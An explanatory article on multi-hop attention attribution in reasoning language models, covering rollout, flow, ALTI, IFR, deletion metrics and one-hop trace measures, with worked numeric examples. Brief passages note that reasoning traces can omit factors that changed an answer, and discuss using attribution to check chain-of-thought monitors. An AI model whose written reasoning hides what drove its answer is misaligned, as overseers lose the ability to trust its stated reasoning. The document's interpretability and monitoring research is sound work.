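# Multi-hop attention propagation: tracing indirect influence through long reasoning chains

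## How attention moves information through a model and its own output

Multi-hop attention propagation is a family of methods for estimating how much an early piece of text contributed to something a language model generated much later, when the contribution passed through other text in between. The methods matter most for reasoning models, which write a long reasoning trace between the prompt and the final answer. A step is one sentence or similar unit of the trace. A model may use a fact from the prompt in a calculation in one step, use the result in another calculation ten steps later, and base its answer only on the last result. Propagation methods trace such chains through attention, the mechanism by which a model combines information from different places in a text.

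The most obvious use of tracing influence is to find which premises an answer rests on. Reading the reasoning trace as English is a poor substitute because traces often leave out factors that changed the answer, as Levy, Elyoseph and colleagues (2025) note in their review of the evidence in *State over Tokens*. If an answer is wrong, a map of which steps influenced which also narrows down where the error came in. Walker and Ewetz (2025), in *Explaining the Reasoning of Large Language Models Using Attribution Graphs*, hope their method can be used for this kind of debugging. For monitoring traces for signs of misbehaviour, Korbak, Balesni and colleagues (2025), in *Chain of Thought Monitorability*, suggest checking whether the tokens a monitor treats as important are also ranked as important by methods that examine the model's internals.

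The scores can also guide training. In *Tracing the Evidence*, Yuan, Wang and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned a model that handles images and text using reinforcement learning, which strengthens outputs that earn a reward. They gave the highest-scoring 40% of response tokens a weight of 1.5 and the rest a weight of 1, and the model's visual reasoning improved.

### Inside one pass through the network

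Nearly all leading language models are transformers, which process text as tokens (words or fragments of words). A transformer turns each token into a vector, a long list of numbers, and passes the vectors through a stack of layers. Each position in the text keeps its own vector through every layer, and each layer adds to that vector instead of replacing it. *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits* (Elhage, Nanda and colleagues, 2021) calls this running sum the residual stream and describes it as a communication channel, the only one through which layers pass results to one another. Whatever one layer adds stays there unless a later layer removes it. The vector at a given position and layer is called a hidden state.

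A layer has two parts. The feed-forward network processes each position separately. Attention moves information between positions, and it is the only part that does. It consists of several heads working in parallel, each with its own learned matrices. Ferrando, Sarti and colleagues (2024), in *A Primer on the Inner Workings of Transformer-based Language Models*, set out the arithmetic. For a position $i$, the head computes a query vector $q_i$, and for every position $j$ up to and including $i$ it computes a key vector $k_j$. The match between them, $s_{ij} = q_i \cdot k_j / \sqrt{d_h}$, where $d_h$ is the length of these vectors, goes through a function named softmax:

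$$a_{ij} = \frac{e^{s_{ij}}}{\sum_{k \le i} e^{s_{ik}}}$$

The result $a_{ij}$ is the attention weight, the share that position $i$ gives to position $j$. Softmax makes the shares each position gives positive and makes them add up to 1. The weights below are invented, for one head and a four-token text. Each row is for the position that gathers information, and each column is for the position it gathers from.

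| | Ann | owns | two | dogs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Ann** | 1.00 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| **owns** | 0.73 | 0.27 | 0 | 0 |
| **two** | 0.20 | 0.50 | 0.30 | 0 |
| **dogs** | 0.30 | 0.10 | 0.50 | 0.10 |

In the row for "owns", match scores of 1 and 0 give $e/(e+1) = 0.73$ and $1/(e+1) = 0.27$. The zeros in the upper right come from the causal mask, a rule that prevents every position from attending to later ones. During training, the model must not have access to the token it is predicting, and during generation, later tokens do not exist yet. Because of the mask, later text cannot change the hidden states of earlier positions, so the software running the model can store what it needs from them (the key-value cache) and reuse it for each new token.

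The weights settle where a head gathers from. What it gathers is a separate matter. For each position the head computes a value vector $v_j$ from the residual stream, mixes these vectors in proportion to the weights, passes the mixture through an output matrix $W_O$, and adds the result to the residual stream at position $i$:

$$\text{output}_i = \Big(\sum_{j \le i} a_{ij}\, v_j\Big) W_O$$

A large attention weight can therefore produce a small contribution. A weight of 0.5 on a vector of length 0.1 adds a vector of length 0.05 to the mixture, while a weight of 0.1 on a vector of length 2 adds a vector four times as long, at 0.2. Ferrando and colleagues point out that attention weights alone don't account for the size of the vectors they multiply. For this reason, several methods replace the raw weight with a better measure of contribution.

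After the last layer, the model converts the hidden state at the final position into a probability for every token in its vocabulary. The software picks one token, usually by sampling, appends it to the text, and runs the network again.

### Two routes from an early token to a late one

Suppose a number at position 5 of a prompt influences a token at position 900. An attention head may read the number directly. Its information can also pass through other positions, either across the model's layers or through the text the model generates.

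In a model with 36 layers, a head in layer 1 can bring information about the number from position 5 to position 40. A head in layer 2 reads the residual stream as layer 1 left it, so it can bring that information from position 40 to position 300, and a head in some higher layer can bring it from there to position 900. Between these moves, the residual stream carries the information up through the layers at the same position. All heads in a layer work at the same time on the output of the layer below, so each layer allows at most one move between positions, and 36 layers allow at most 36. Because this happens at every position at once, hidden states soon mix information from many tokens. Abnar and Zuidema (2020) stress in *Quantifying Attention Flow in Transformers* that, because of this mixing, a weight on position 40 in the higher layers is no longer a weight on the token at position 40.

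The route through the text starts at the top layer, whose output no attention head can read because there is no layer above it. The model uses that output only to choose the next token, which then enters the network at the bottom like any other. As Korbak and colleagues observe, this is the only way for information to get from later layers back to earlier ones. Each new token can draw on the full depth of the network again, so the number of moves in a chain can grow with the length of the trace, into the thousands if the trace is that long.

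Brown-Cohen, Lindner and Shah (2026), in *Quantifying the Necessity of Chain of Thought through Opaque Serial Depth*, made this contrast exact. They define opaque serial depth as the length of the longest chain of elementary operations, such as additions and multiplications, that a model can carry out between one interpretable point and the next. For an ordinary transformer, they treat every token as such a point, and the depth grows as $O(L(\log T + \log D))$, with $L$ layers, $T$ tokens and vectors of $D$ numbers. For Google's Gemma 3 27B model, their upper bound is $11{,}322 + 20\log_2 T$, so doubling the length of the text adds only 20 operations to the bound. By contrast, each token the model generates adds another full pass through the network.

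The two routes also differ in how much information each move can carry. A hidden state holds thousands of numbers, while a sampled token is one choice from a vocabulary, which is at most 17 bits if the vocabulary has 100,000 entries. The route through the layers can therefore carry more per move, but it allows fewer moves than the route through the text. Influence probably travels by both, since a token generated at position 300 also has a hidden state there, and later heads read that hidden state rather than the token alone.

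Levy and colleagues put more weight on the text. They compare the model to a person who must solve a problem on a whiteboard, adding one word at a time and losing all memory every ten seconds. They argue that only the tokens carry information from one cycle to the next, because the model could recompute everything in the key-value cache from them. This is true of the sequence as a whole, but information can still travel through the layers. The hidden state at a comma in the trace depends on everything before the comma, including the prompt, and may carry facts that the comma itself does not express.

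Their argument also implies that even a perfect map of which tokens influenced which would not show what the model computed from them. Suppose a process computes the Catalan numbers (a sequence from counting problems) one after another and writes 1, 1, 2, 5, 14, 42. All the earlier numbers went into 42, but the list does not give the formula that combined them.

### Edges, paths and effects

Suppose Ann learns that a concert starts at seven and tells Ben. Cleo, who has to decide when to leave home, hears about it from both Ann and Ben. She gives Ben's message a weight of 0.8 and Ann's a weight of 0.2. Ben got 0.9 of his information from Ann and 0.1 from an old poster.

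Each link from an earlier source to a later receiver is an edge, and the number on it is its weight. A path is a chain of edges, and each edge counts as one hop. Ann is connected to Cleo by a one-hop path with weight 0.2 and a two-hop path through Ben. Multiplying the weights along the longer path gives 0.9 × 0.8 = 0.72, and adding the two paths gives 0.92. The remaining 0.08 goes to the poster.

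An attribution score measures how much a source contributed to a chosen output. Counting only direct links gives Ann a score of 0.2, a quarter of Ben's. Counting all paths raises her score to 0.92, because most of Ben's contribution came from Ann. Multi-hop propagation computes this score by multiplying the edge weights along each path and summing over paths.

Effects describe what would happen if someone changed something. The direct effect of Ann's news on Cleo is how much Cleo's departure time would change if Ann had told her a different time while Ben's message stayed the same. The total effect is how much it would change if Ann had learned a different time to begin with and Ben had passed that on too. The multiplied weights may not match either effect. For example, Cleo might give Ann's remark a weight of 0.2 but still leave at the time Ben gave her, whatever Ann says, in which case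 the direct effect is zero. Faithfulness is how well attribution scores match what a model relied on, as shown by interventions, and researchers have long disputed how faithful attention weights are.

In a reasoning trace, tokens or whole steps take the place of the people. An edge between two tokens usually summarizes everything that happened between them across the layers, so its weight might be attention averaged over heads and layers, or it might come from a different measurement. Ferrando and colleagues describe two common alternatives. The gradient measures how sensitive the output is to small changes in a token's vector. Removal means taking the token out and recording how far the probability of the output falls.

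### Testing a set of scores by deletion

Researchers have no list of the tokens a model relied on, so they cannot check attribution scores directly. They usually use the deletion test instead, removing tokens in order of attribution score, highest first, and measuring how fast the probability of the original output falls. If the scores identified the tokens that mattered, the probability should fall early.

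Petsiuk, Das and Saenko (2018), in *RISE*, proposed a version of this test for image classifiers. Until then, importance maps were usually evaluated by comparing them with boxes that people had drawn around the object. Petsiuk et al. objected that a classifier may recognise a car partly from the road under it, in which case a map that correctly highlights the road would be marked wrong. Their deletion metric blanks out pixels from most to least important and plots the probability of the predicted class. A sharp drop, and so a small area under the curve, means a good explanation. RISE was the name of their method for producing importance maps, but later papers on language models use it for the area under the curve.

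For text, Walker and Ewetz replace the sentences of the prompt with end-of-sequence tokens, one sentence after another. Yuan and colleagues, whose prompts also contain images, sort the input tokens into up to 20 groups by score, blur the selected parts of the image and put padding tokens in place of the selected words. They hold the generated trace fixed throughout and measure its likelihood as the geometric mean of its tokens' probabilities. Calling this likelihood $f_k$ after the removal of $k$ groups out of $K$, they rescale it so that it starts at 1 and ends at 0:

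$$r_k = \min_{j \le k} \frac{f_j - f_K}{f_0 - f_K}$$

The minimum keeps the curve from rising again. RISE is the area under $r$, and lower is better.

RISE depends only on the order of the scores. Walker, Simon and colleagues showed in *Attribution Quality Metrics with Magnitude Alignment* that adding the same constant to every score does not change RISE, even though the constant gives credit to features that had no influence. Their alternative, MAS (Magnitude Aligned Scoring), adds a penalty of $|r_k - m_k|$ at each stage, where $m_k$ is the share of the total attribution that belongs to the tokens still in place. The deletion version of MAS is the area under $r_k + |r_k - m_k|$, and a lower value is again better.

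Suppose two methods, A and B, rank the four sentences of a prompt in the same order. Method A scores them 0.7, 0.2, 0.1 and 0, and method B scores them 0.4, 0.3, 0.2 and 0.1.

| Sentences removed | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Response left ($r$) | 1.0 | 0.3 | 0.1 | 0 | 0 |
| Attribution left, method A | 1.0 | 0.3 | 0.1 | 0 | 0 |
| Attribution left, method B | 1.0 | 0.6 | 0.3 | 0.1 | 0 |

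Both methods get a RISE of 0.225. Method A's scores match the response exactly, so its MAS is also 0.225, while the penalty raises method B's MAS to 0.375.

The penalty can change which importance map scores higher. Walker and colleagues scored two maps for a picture of a warplane by insertion, the reverse of deletion, in which pixels are restored starting with the most important and a higher score is better. On the response alone, a noisy map scored 0.992 and a sharp one 0.975. After they subtracted the penalties, the sharp map scored higher, at 0.908 to 0.809.

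Text with parts removed differs from ordinary text, which can distort any of these scores. The scores also can't be compared directly between papers, because removing a whole sentence gives a different curve from removing a twentieth of the input tokens. A RISE of 0.2 from Walker and Ewetz is therefore not necessarily as good as the same score from Yuan and colleagues.

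## Why the answer's direct attention misses earlier premises

Suppose a prompt contains two facts, P ("Mia bought three boxes of 12 eggs and dropped half of the eggs") and Q ("The shop opens at nine"), and asks how many whole eggs Mia has left. The model writes two steps, S1 ("3 × 12 = 36") and S2 ("half of 36 is 18"), and then the answer A, "18". The attention weights below are invented, and each row lists the weights for the piece of text that is attending.

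| | P | Q | S1 | S2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **S1** | 0.9 | 0.1 | | |
| **S2** | 0.1 | 0.1 | 0.8 | |
| **A** | 0.05 | 0.05 | 0.2 | 0.7 |

The answer gives P and Q the same weight, 0.05, so by direct attention the eggs matter no more than the opening hours. When the model writes "18", it has little reason to go back to P because S2 already contains the number. But the number in S2 came from S1, and the number in S1 came from P. Each premise has four paths to the answer:

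| Path to A | From P | From Q |
|---|---|---|
| Direct | 0.05 | 0.05 |
| Through S1 | 0.9 × 0.2 = 0.18 | 0.1 × 0.2 = 0.02 |
| Through S2 | 0.1 × 0.7 = 0.07 | 0.1 × 0.7 = 0.07 |
| Through S1, then S2 | 0.9 × 0.8 × 0.7 = 0.504 | 0.1 × 0.8 × 0.7 = 0.056 |
| **Total** | **0.804** | **0.196** |

The totals add up to 1 because every path traces back to P or Q. The direct link makes up about a quarter of Q's total but only 6% of P's. Direct attention therefore most understates the influence of premises that the model used early and then carried forward in its own words. In a long calculation, these are often the most important premises.

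### Longer traces make it worse

The weights in a row add up to 1, so any weight on a new step has to come from something else. Suppose the model writes one more step, S3, before answering ("so 18 eggs are whole"). S3 gives 0.8 to S2, 0.1 to S1 and 0.05 to each premise. The answer now gives 0.7 to S3, 0.2 to S2, 0.06 to S1 and 0.02 to each premise. P's direct score drops from 0.05 to 0.02, but its total over all paths drops only from 0.804 to 0.795.

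In *A Conditional No-Hair Theorem for Transformers*, Xiang (2026) calculates how fast this dilution can happen. If a head spreads its attention evenly, a prompt of $n$ tokens gets $n/(n+t)$ of that attention after the model has generated $t$ tokens. A 100-token prompt gets half of the attention after 100 generated tokens, 10% after 900 and 1% after 9,900.

Real heads don't spread their attention evenly. Xiang proves that the prompt's share can be at most $e^{\Delta}$ times the even share, where $\Delta$ is the gap between the highest and lowest match scores in the row. In an untrained version of Pythia-160m, a small open language model, the median gap was about 2. After training it was 17 to 18 in the early layers, which makes $e^{\Delta}$ more than ten million. The prompt's share must still go to zero eventually, but at the lengths models reach, a trained head could give the prompt nearly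 all of its attention without exceeding the limit.

Xiang ran models on pairs of different prompts followed by the same human-written text, and measured the difference between the hidden states along that text. The difference shrank with position $t$ in the text roughly as $t^{-\alpha}$, where $\alpha = 1$ is the rate for a head that spreads its attention evenly. In the first layer, a position can only get information about the prompt by attending to it directly, since the tokens after the prompt are identical in both runs. In that layer, $\alpha$ was 0.97 for the trained Pythia-160m and 0.87 for the larger Pythia-1b. In the last layer, it was 0.66 and 0.58. A tenfold longer text thus cuts the difference to between a tenth and a seventh in the first layer, but only to about a quarter in the last. Xiang attributes the slower decay to relay, in which later layers also pick up information about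 the prompt from positions that gathered it earlier. The models were small and the texts no longer than about 2,000 tokens, but the result fits the egg example, where the indirect contribution outlasts the direct one.

The same arithmetic applies to images. *Look on Demand* (2026) points out that the number of image tokens stays fixed while the model keeps adding text, so the softmax denominator grows and the image's share of attention shrinks.

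Some of the attention the prompt keeps does not go to premises. Many models have an attention sink, a token (often the first) that receives a lot of attention but passes on little information. *Robust Reasoning Benchmark* (2026) reports that deeper layers directed up to 32.9% of their attention, on average, to the system prompt (the standing instructions at the start of the text), and interprets this as a sink. Direct attention can therefore overstate the influence of some parts of a prompt and understate the influence of others.

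### A better measure of the direct link doesn't fix it

One might blame the raw attention weight, which ignores the size of the vectors it multiplies. Pan, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Long-Horizon Interpretability*, ran a pilot study with a more careful measure and found the same problem. (The paper's own method, FlashTrace, passes credit from the answer back through the reasoning tokens to the prompt.)

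The task came from RULER, a benchmark for long texts. The prompt contained a chain of variable assignments, such as X1 = 5 and X2 = X1, scattered among irrelevant text. The model, Qwen-3 8B, had to follow the chain, and it answered correctly both with and without reasoning first. Pan and colleagues then used AttnLRP to score the relevance of the earlier tokens. AttnLRP starts with the model's score for an output token and works backwards through the network, dividing the score among the inputs of each operation until all of it has reached the tokens. This accounts for the value vectors, the feed-forward networks and the mixing across layers.

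When the model answered immediately, about 80% of the attribution fell on generated tokens, presumably the earlier tokens of the answer, and 19% fell on the prompt. When it reasoned first, over 90% fell on generated tokens and 7% on the prompt.

Pan and colleagues also measured the recovery rate, the fraction of the truly relevant prompt tokens that appear in the top 10% of the ranking. It fell from 26% to 9%, while a random ranking would get 10%. The ranking includes only prompt tokens, so the rate would not have fallen if the trace had only reduced every prompt token's credit equally. The order of the prompt tokens had also stopped indicating their relevance, much as P and Q ended up tied.

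AttnLRP has this problem because it traces influence back through the network's layers and stops at the input tokens. It treats a "36" that the model wrote itself like any other input, so it doesn't trace what led the model to write it.

The pilot is weak evidence because it used a single example. According to the appendix, its recovery figures came from a perturbation method, a form of removal, although the main text mentions only AttnLRP. The paper's larger tests give a better idea of the typical size of the problem. On four versions of the variable-tracking task, with 100 correctly answered examples each, AttnLRP recovered 17% to 23% of the relevant tokens, slightly better than chance. The perturbation method recovered only 1% to 6%, probably because the model can still read the value from its reasoning trace when the premise is masked, so the answer hardly changes. These tests didn't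 include immediate answers for comparison, so they don't show how much of the loss the trace caused.

Yuan and colleagues give a more striking example from a model that handles images. Their method, VTRACE, adds up contributions over all paths from an input token to the output. In a picture of an officer, they treat the cap as the decisive evidence. The cap ranked 164th of 176 image patches by direct score, 51st when they followed only the strongest path, and 2nd when they added up all paths. Its influence had passed through several words in the trace, including "wearing" and "badge".

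The strongest path was not enough because the influence was spread across many paths. A patch with twenty paths of weight 0.01 has a total of 0.2, twice that of a patch with a single path of weight 0.1, but ranking by strongest path puts the second patch far ahead. This would not matter in the egg example, where one path carries 0.504 of P's total of 0.804.

The cap is one example that Yuan and colleagues picked to illustrate their point, and a person judged from the picture that the cap was decisive. The model may have relied on something else, as Petsiuk and colleagues objected about hand-drawn boxes. Still, the example shows that the choice between one hop and many can move a token from near the bottom of a ranking to near the top.

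### One-hop measures that people use on traces

Several methods for analysing traces still use one-hop scores. Some partly avoid the problem by measuring attention from the whole trace instead of only from the answer.

Li, Dong and colleagues (2025), in *Attention Illuminates LLM Reasoning*, score each token by the average attention it receives from later ones. They first sort the heads by how far back they look on average, and keep roughly the 30% that look furthest. With $\bar a_{ts}$ for the average weight that these heads give from position $t$ to position $s$, the score, called Future Attention Influence, is

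$$\text{FAI}_s = \frac{1}{|\mathcal{T}(s)|} \sum_{t \in \mathcal{T}(s)} \bar a_{ts}$$

where $\mathcal{T}(s)$ is a window of later positions in the response, by default those 10 to 50 tokens after $s$. Tokens with high scores tended to be definitions, intermediate results or decision points, and Li and colleagues call them anchors. The peaks often matched those from receiver heads, which other researchers had picked out because their attention concentrates on a few places. Anchors also tended to come at or just after a point where the model looked further back than usual, as if to plan the next phrase. This happened for 53% of peaks, against 37% by chance, and gave the pattern its name, preplan-and-anchor.

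To test whether anchors matter, Li and colleagues replaced a token in the model's responses to 70 maths problems with another likely candidate and let the model continue from there. They compared the words of the new and original continuations using Jaccard similarity, the number of words the two share divided by the number that appear in either. Average similarity was 0.534 after changes at high-scoring positions and 0.631 after changes at low-scoring ones, and the high-scoring positions caused the bigger change in 87% of trials. Because the model could rewrite everything that followed, this tests total effects, which a one-hop score predicted to some extent. However, Jaccard similarity only measures wording, and a continuation can reach the same result in quite different words.

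Li and colleagues also used the scores in training, giving extra weight to the highest-scoring 40% of tokens during reinforcement learning. Accuracy on Countdown, a number puzzle, was 60.4%, compared with 52.6% for ordinary training and 55.0% when random tokens got the extra weight.

On the egg example, averaging over all later text without a window gives P a score of (0.9 + 0.1 + 0.05) / 3 = 0.35 and Q a score of 0.083. This breaks the tie because it counts the attention from S1. But the score doesn't measure influence on a particular answer. If S1 had been a false start that S2 and A ignored, P would still score at least 0.3 because of S1's attention. Models often abandon approaches in long traces, and a premise that served only an abandoned approach would look important. Using the 50-token window would also leave out any direct influence beyond that distance.

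Step-Saliency, from Xu, Pan and colleagues (2026), in *Reasoning Fails Where Step Flow Breaks*, replaces the raw weight with the weight times a gradient. For one layer with $H$ heads, the influence of token $k$ on token $t$ is

$$I_{tk} = \frac{1}{H} \sum_{h=1}^{H} \left| a_{tk}^{(h)} \, \frac{\partial \mathcal{L}_t}{\partial a_{tk}^{(h)}} \right|$$

where $\mathcal{L}_t$ is the negative log-probability of the token at $t$. Here the gradient is for the attention weight rather than the token's vector, so a large weight that makes no difference to the output gets a low score. Xu and colleagues rescale each row to add up to 1 and then average over all pairs of tokens in two steps. The result is a map with one number for each pair of steps, which is much easier to read than one with millions of entries for pairs of tokens.

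Xu and colleagues compared maps of correct and incorrect responses to the same prompts. In the early layers, incorrect traces relied mostly on the current step and its neighbours and little on the question, a pattern they call Shallow Lock-in. In the deep layers, the influence of the reasoning on the final summary faded in all traces, but faster in the incorrect ones (Deep Decay). The summary then depended mainly on itself and the last few steps. Their intervention, StepFlow, keeps a minimum of attention on earlier text in the early layers and adds a little of the previous step's content to the next one in the deep layers. Without retraining, it raised accuracy on maths, science and coding problems for all the models they tried. This suggests that the weak links to earlier text were partly a cause of the errors and not just a symptom.

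Each entry in the map covers one hop, since it counts only the later step's direct attention to the earlier one. A faint entry between the summary and an early step may mean that the model lost the information in that step, or that a later step restated it, as S2 did with the egg count. Comparing correct and incorrect traces is informative in either case, but a single faint entry doesn't show which of the two happened.

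*Attention Reveals More Than Tokens* (Zhang, Srinivasa and colleagues, 2025) uses the attention of intermediate tokens to find facts that a model has overlooked. In one example, a long text says in one place that Nancy is 92 and in another that Quinn is 77 years younger than Nancy. When asked for Quinn's age, the model finds the sentence about Quinn but then writes that it doesn't know how old Nancy is. In a case like this, Zhang and colleagues found that the first tokens of the reasoning gave substantial attention to both facts, while later tokens returned only to the fact the model had mentioned. A reader who looked only at attention from the end of the trace would have missed the other fact.

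Their method, Attrieval, works in these steps:

- It averages the attention from every reasoning token to the prompt, over all heads in the last quarter of the layers.
- It splits the prompt into facts at punctuation marks and discards as probable sinks any that are among the most-attended for at least 99% of the reasoning tokens.
- It ranks the remaining facts by their average attention and puts the top ten back into the prompt for a second attempt.

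On questions like the one about Quinn, in texts of 32,000 tokens, this raised the accuracy of Llama-3.2-3B from 14% to 57%. Using only the reasoning tokens whose predictions depended most on the text raised it to 61%. But when Zhang and colleagues used attention from random tokens instead of the model's reasoning, accuracy still reached 48%, so most of the gain didn't depend on what the model was reasoning about. Results on more natural questions were mixed. On MuSiQue, where the answer requires combining several passages, the same model went from 18% to 23% at that length, while on the similar HotpotQA its average over all lengths stayed at 63%.

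Attrieval needs only one hop because it looks for facts that some reasoning token attended to, whether or not they affected the answer. The problem in the example about Quinn was that Nancy's age had no useful effect on the answer.

### When the direct link is the right thing to measure

The answer's direct attention weights are the relevant evidence when the question is whether the model went back to the prompt when it wrote "18" or took the number from S2. Those weights are 0.05 on P and 0.7 on S2, and P's total of 0.804 would be misleading. The same applies to a medical assistant that should recheck the prescribed dose in a patient's record before making its final recommendation. Adding up all paths would give the record a high score even if the model read it only once, at the start. A strong direct link can also be a warning sign. If the prompt contains a hint and the answer draws on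 it directly, with little passing through the steps, the written reasoning may have had little to do with the answer.

These questions are all about direct effects. The obvious way to check a one-hop score against a direct effect is to change the premise and leave the trace as it is. In the egg example, this means changing 12 to 10 in P while keeping "36" and "18" in the steps. If the answer is still "18", the direct effect is probably small.

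However, this experiment blocks only the route through the text. The hidden states at "36" and "18" still change with P, even though the words stay the same. Xiang measured this situation, using different prompts followed by identical text, and found that relay through other positions was a substantial part of what remained in the deeper layers. A stricter test would block only the attention from the answer's positions to P, so that the steps keep their original hidden states.

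## Following attention through the layers: rollout and flow

A few years before long reasoning traces became common, researchers began propagating attention to trace how information passes through hidden states. Abnar and Zuidema were studying a small six-layer model whose attention looked almost uniform above the third layer. Attention weights in those upper layers no longer correspond to single tokens, so they proposed two ways of tracing them back to the words, attention rollout and attention flow. Both methods treat the model as a graph in which each position in each layer is a node, with edges to the nodes it drew information from in the layer below, so each hop crosses one layer.

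### Attention rollout

Rollout has three steps:

1. Average the attention weights over the heads in each layer. This gives one matrix $W_l$ for layer $l$.
2. Mix in the residual connection. Attention adds what it gathers to what a position already holds, so a layer turns the hidden states $V$ into roughly $V + W_l V = (W_l + I)V$, where the identity matrix $I$ links each position to itself. The rows of $W_l + I$ add up to 2, so rollout halves them: $A_l = 0.5\,W_l + 0.5\,I$.
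3. Multiply the matrices of all $L$ layers: $R = A_L A_{L-1} \cdots A_1$. The entry $R_{ij}$ is the score of input token $j$ for position $i$ at the top.

Multiplying the matrices carries out the path arithmetic from the example of Ann, Ben and Cleo. The plain average over heads and the equal split in step 2 are assumptions.

Suppose a two-layer model reads "Old dogs sleep". In the first layer, "dogs" gives 0.8 to "Old" and 0.2 to itself, and "sleep" gives 0.2 to "Old", 0.2 to "dogs" and 0.6 to itself. In the second layer, "sleep" gives 0.2 to "Old", 0.6 to "dogs" and 0.2 to itself. After step 2, the first-layer matrix and the second-layer row for "sleep" are

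$$A_1 = \begin{pmatrix} 1 & 0 & 0 \\ 0.4 & 0.6 & 0 \\ 0.1 & 0.1 & 0.8 \end{pmatrix}, \qquad a_2 = (0.1,\ 0.3,\ 0.6)$$

Multiplying the two layers' matrices gives "sleep" rollout scores of 0.28 for "Old", 0.24 for "dogs" and 0.48 for "sleep". The score for "Old" is the sum over three paths, 0.1 × 1 + 0.3 × 0.4 + 0.6 × 0.1. In the second layer alone, the weight on "dogs" is three times the weight on "Old". Rollout scores "Old" slightly higher than "dogs" because 40% of the first layer's weight at "dogs" is on "Old".

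The product has some theoretical backing as a limit on influence. *On the Runway Cascade of Transformers for Language Modeling* (Lee and Clark, 2026) proves that the sensitivity of a hidden state to one $r$ layers below is at most $C^r$ times the matching entry in the product of $(I + A)$ over those layers, where $A$ is the attention matrix and $C$ is a constant. Rollout halves each of these matrices first, so its score is the same product divided by $2^r$, which is about 69 billion over 36 layers. A high rollout score therefore shows only that a strong influence is possible.

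### Attention flow

Attention flow uses the same graph but treats each weight as a capacity. A path can carry only as much as its lowest-capacity edge allows, and paths that share an edge must share its capacity. A token's score is the maximum flow between it and the output node, which a standard maximum-flow algorithm can find.

In the two-layer example, no two paths to the same token share an edge, so the maximum flow is the sum of each path's narrowest edge. For "Old" this is 0.1 + 0.3 + 0.1 = 0.5.

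| Score for "sleep" | Old | dogs | sleep |
|---|---|---|---|
| Attention in layer 2 | 0.2 | 0.6 | 0.2 |
| Rollout | 0.28 | 0.24 | 0.48 |
| Flow | 0.5 | 0.4 | 0.6 |

The flow scores add up to 1.5 because the algorithm finds each token's maximum separately, as if no other token were using the network's capacity. They are also closer together than the rollout scores. Abnar and Zuidema found the same pattern on real sentences, where flow spread credit over a group of important words while rollout concentrated it on fewer.

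"Quantifying Attention Flow in Transformers" gives the running time for $d$ layers and $n$ tokens as $O(d \cdot n^2)$ for rollout and $O(d^2 \cdot n^4)$ for flow. With 36 layers and 10,000 tokens, $d \cdot n^2$ is 3.6 billion, and $d^2 \cdot n^4$ is its square, about $1.3 \times 10^{19}$. A computer can easily perform the first number of operations, but the second is impractical.

### The original tests

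Abnar and Zuidema tested the methods on a model that predicts whether the next verb should be singular or plural. After "the key to the cabinets", for example, the prediction should depend on "key". For 2,000 sentences, they compared each method's ranking of the words with rankings from blank-out and from the gradient for each word. Blank-out replaces a single word with an "unknown" token and records how much the probability of the correct answer changes. The table gives the average rank correlations, where 1 means the same order and 0 means no relation.

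| | Blank-out | Gradient |
|---|---|---|
| Raw attention, first layer | 0.69 | 0.53 |
| Raw attention, last layer | 0.29 | 0.46 |
| Rollout | 0.71 | 0.54 |
| Flow | 0.70 | 0.61 |

Both methods clearly beat attention in the last layer, which people usually looked at. But attention in the first layer, where each position still holds a single word, did almost as well as rollout. On a second model, DistilBERT trained to classify sentiment, all the correlations with the gradient were close to zero: 0.09 for raw attention in the last layer, 0.13 for rollout and 0.14 for flow. This evidence is thin, and it comes from encoders, in which every position can attend to every other.

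### Replacing the weight on the edge

Rollout and flow both start from raw attention weights, which don't account for the vectors they multiply. *Measuring the Mixing of Contextual Information in the Transformer* (Ferrando, Gállego and Costa-jussà, 2022) introduced ALTI (Aggregation of Layer-wise Token-to-token Interactions), which replaces the weight with a measured contribution.

Apart from constant terms, the output $y_i$ of an attention layer at position $i$ is a sum of vectors $T_{ij}$, one from each position $j$. Each vector includes the attention weights, the value and output matrices, and the rescaling that follows (layer normalization). The vector from position $i$ itself also includes the residual connection, so ALTI measures the residual's share instead of fixing it at half. The contribution of position $j$ depends on how close its vector lies to the output:

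$$c_{ij} = \frac{\max(0,\ \|y_i\|_1 - \|y_i - T_{ij}\|_1)}{\sum_k \max(0,\ \|y_i\|_1 - \|y_i - T_{ik}\|_1)}$$

Here $\|\cdot\|_1$ is the sum of the absolute values of a vector's entries. Suppose the vectors (5, 1), (−3, 1) and (2, 0) add up to the output (4, 2), whose length is 6. Their distances from the output are 2, 8 and 4, so their contributions are in the ratio 4 : 0 : 2, or two thirds, zero and one third. By length alone, they would be one half, one third and one sixth. Kobayashi and colleagues used length in an earlier measure. Ferrando and colleagues object that length ignores direction, and that a few unusually large entries can dominate a length computed from squares.

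However, the second vector did affect the output, which would have been (7, 1) without it. ALTI gives the vector no credit because it pulled away from the result. A token that cancels part of what other tokens contribute can therefore be missing from the explanation.

ALTI combines layers exactly as rollout does, by multiplying the matrices. Ferrando and colleagues tested it by deleting up to half of the tokens, highest-scoring first, and averaging the fall in the probability of the predicted class. For BERT, an encoder, on short film reviews, the average fall was 0.074 with rollout, 0.223 with the best gradient method and 0.317 with ALTI. They also compared edges based on closeness with edges based on length, using the same multiplication and Euclidean distance for both. Closeness scored 0.300 and length 0.134, so the choice of edge matters a great deal. ALTI stops at the last hidden state,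 so it estimates how much of each token went into that state, but not which of the possible outputs the token favoured.

Ferrando and Voita (2024), in *Information Flow Routes*, kept ALTI's closeness measure but changed how the edges are combined. Their method, IFR, gives each attention head its own edges and adds edges for the feed-forward network and the residual connection. It starts at the hidden state that produced the prediction and keeps every incoming edge whose share exceeds a threshold, such as 0.04. It repeats this at each node it reaches, down to the input. This produces a map of routes instead of a single score for each token.

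IFR needs only one run of the model. On 50 sentences such as "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to", IFR took 5 seconds, while an automated method that intervenes on the model's internals took 8 minutes. The routes it found in GPT-2 Small included most of the heads that earlier intervention studies had found for this task. They also included heads that are active in almost any sentence, such as those that attend to the previous token.

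IFR applies its threshold to single edges, so it can keep a long path that carries almost nothing. With a threshold of 0.04, it would keep a path of ten edges with a share of 0.1 each, although their product is one ten-billionth. It would also drop fifty edges with a share of 0.02 each, even though together they make up everything that reached the node. This is a problem when influence is spread over many weak paths, as it was for the officer's cap.

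In *Generalized Attention Flow*, Azarkhalili and Libbrecht (2025) returned to maximum flow and added gradients. They tried three capacities, each averaged over heads: the attention weight, the gradient of the output with respect to that weight, and the product of the two. They set negative values to zero in the two versions that use gradients. Because a gradient depends on the chosen output, these versions can explain one class rather than another, which ALTI cannot do.

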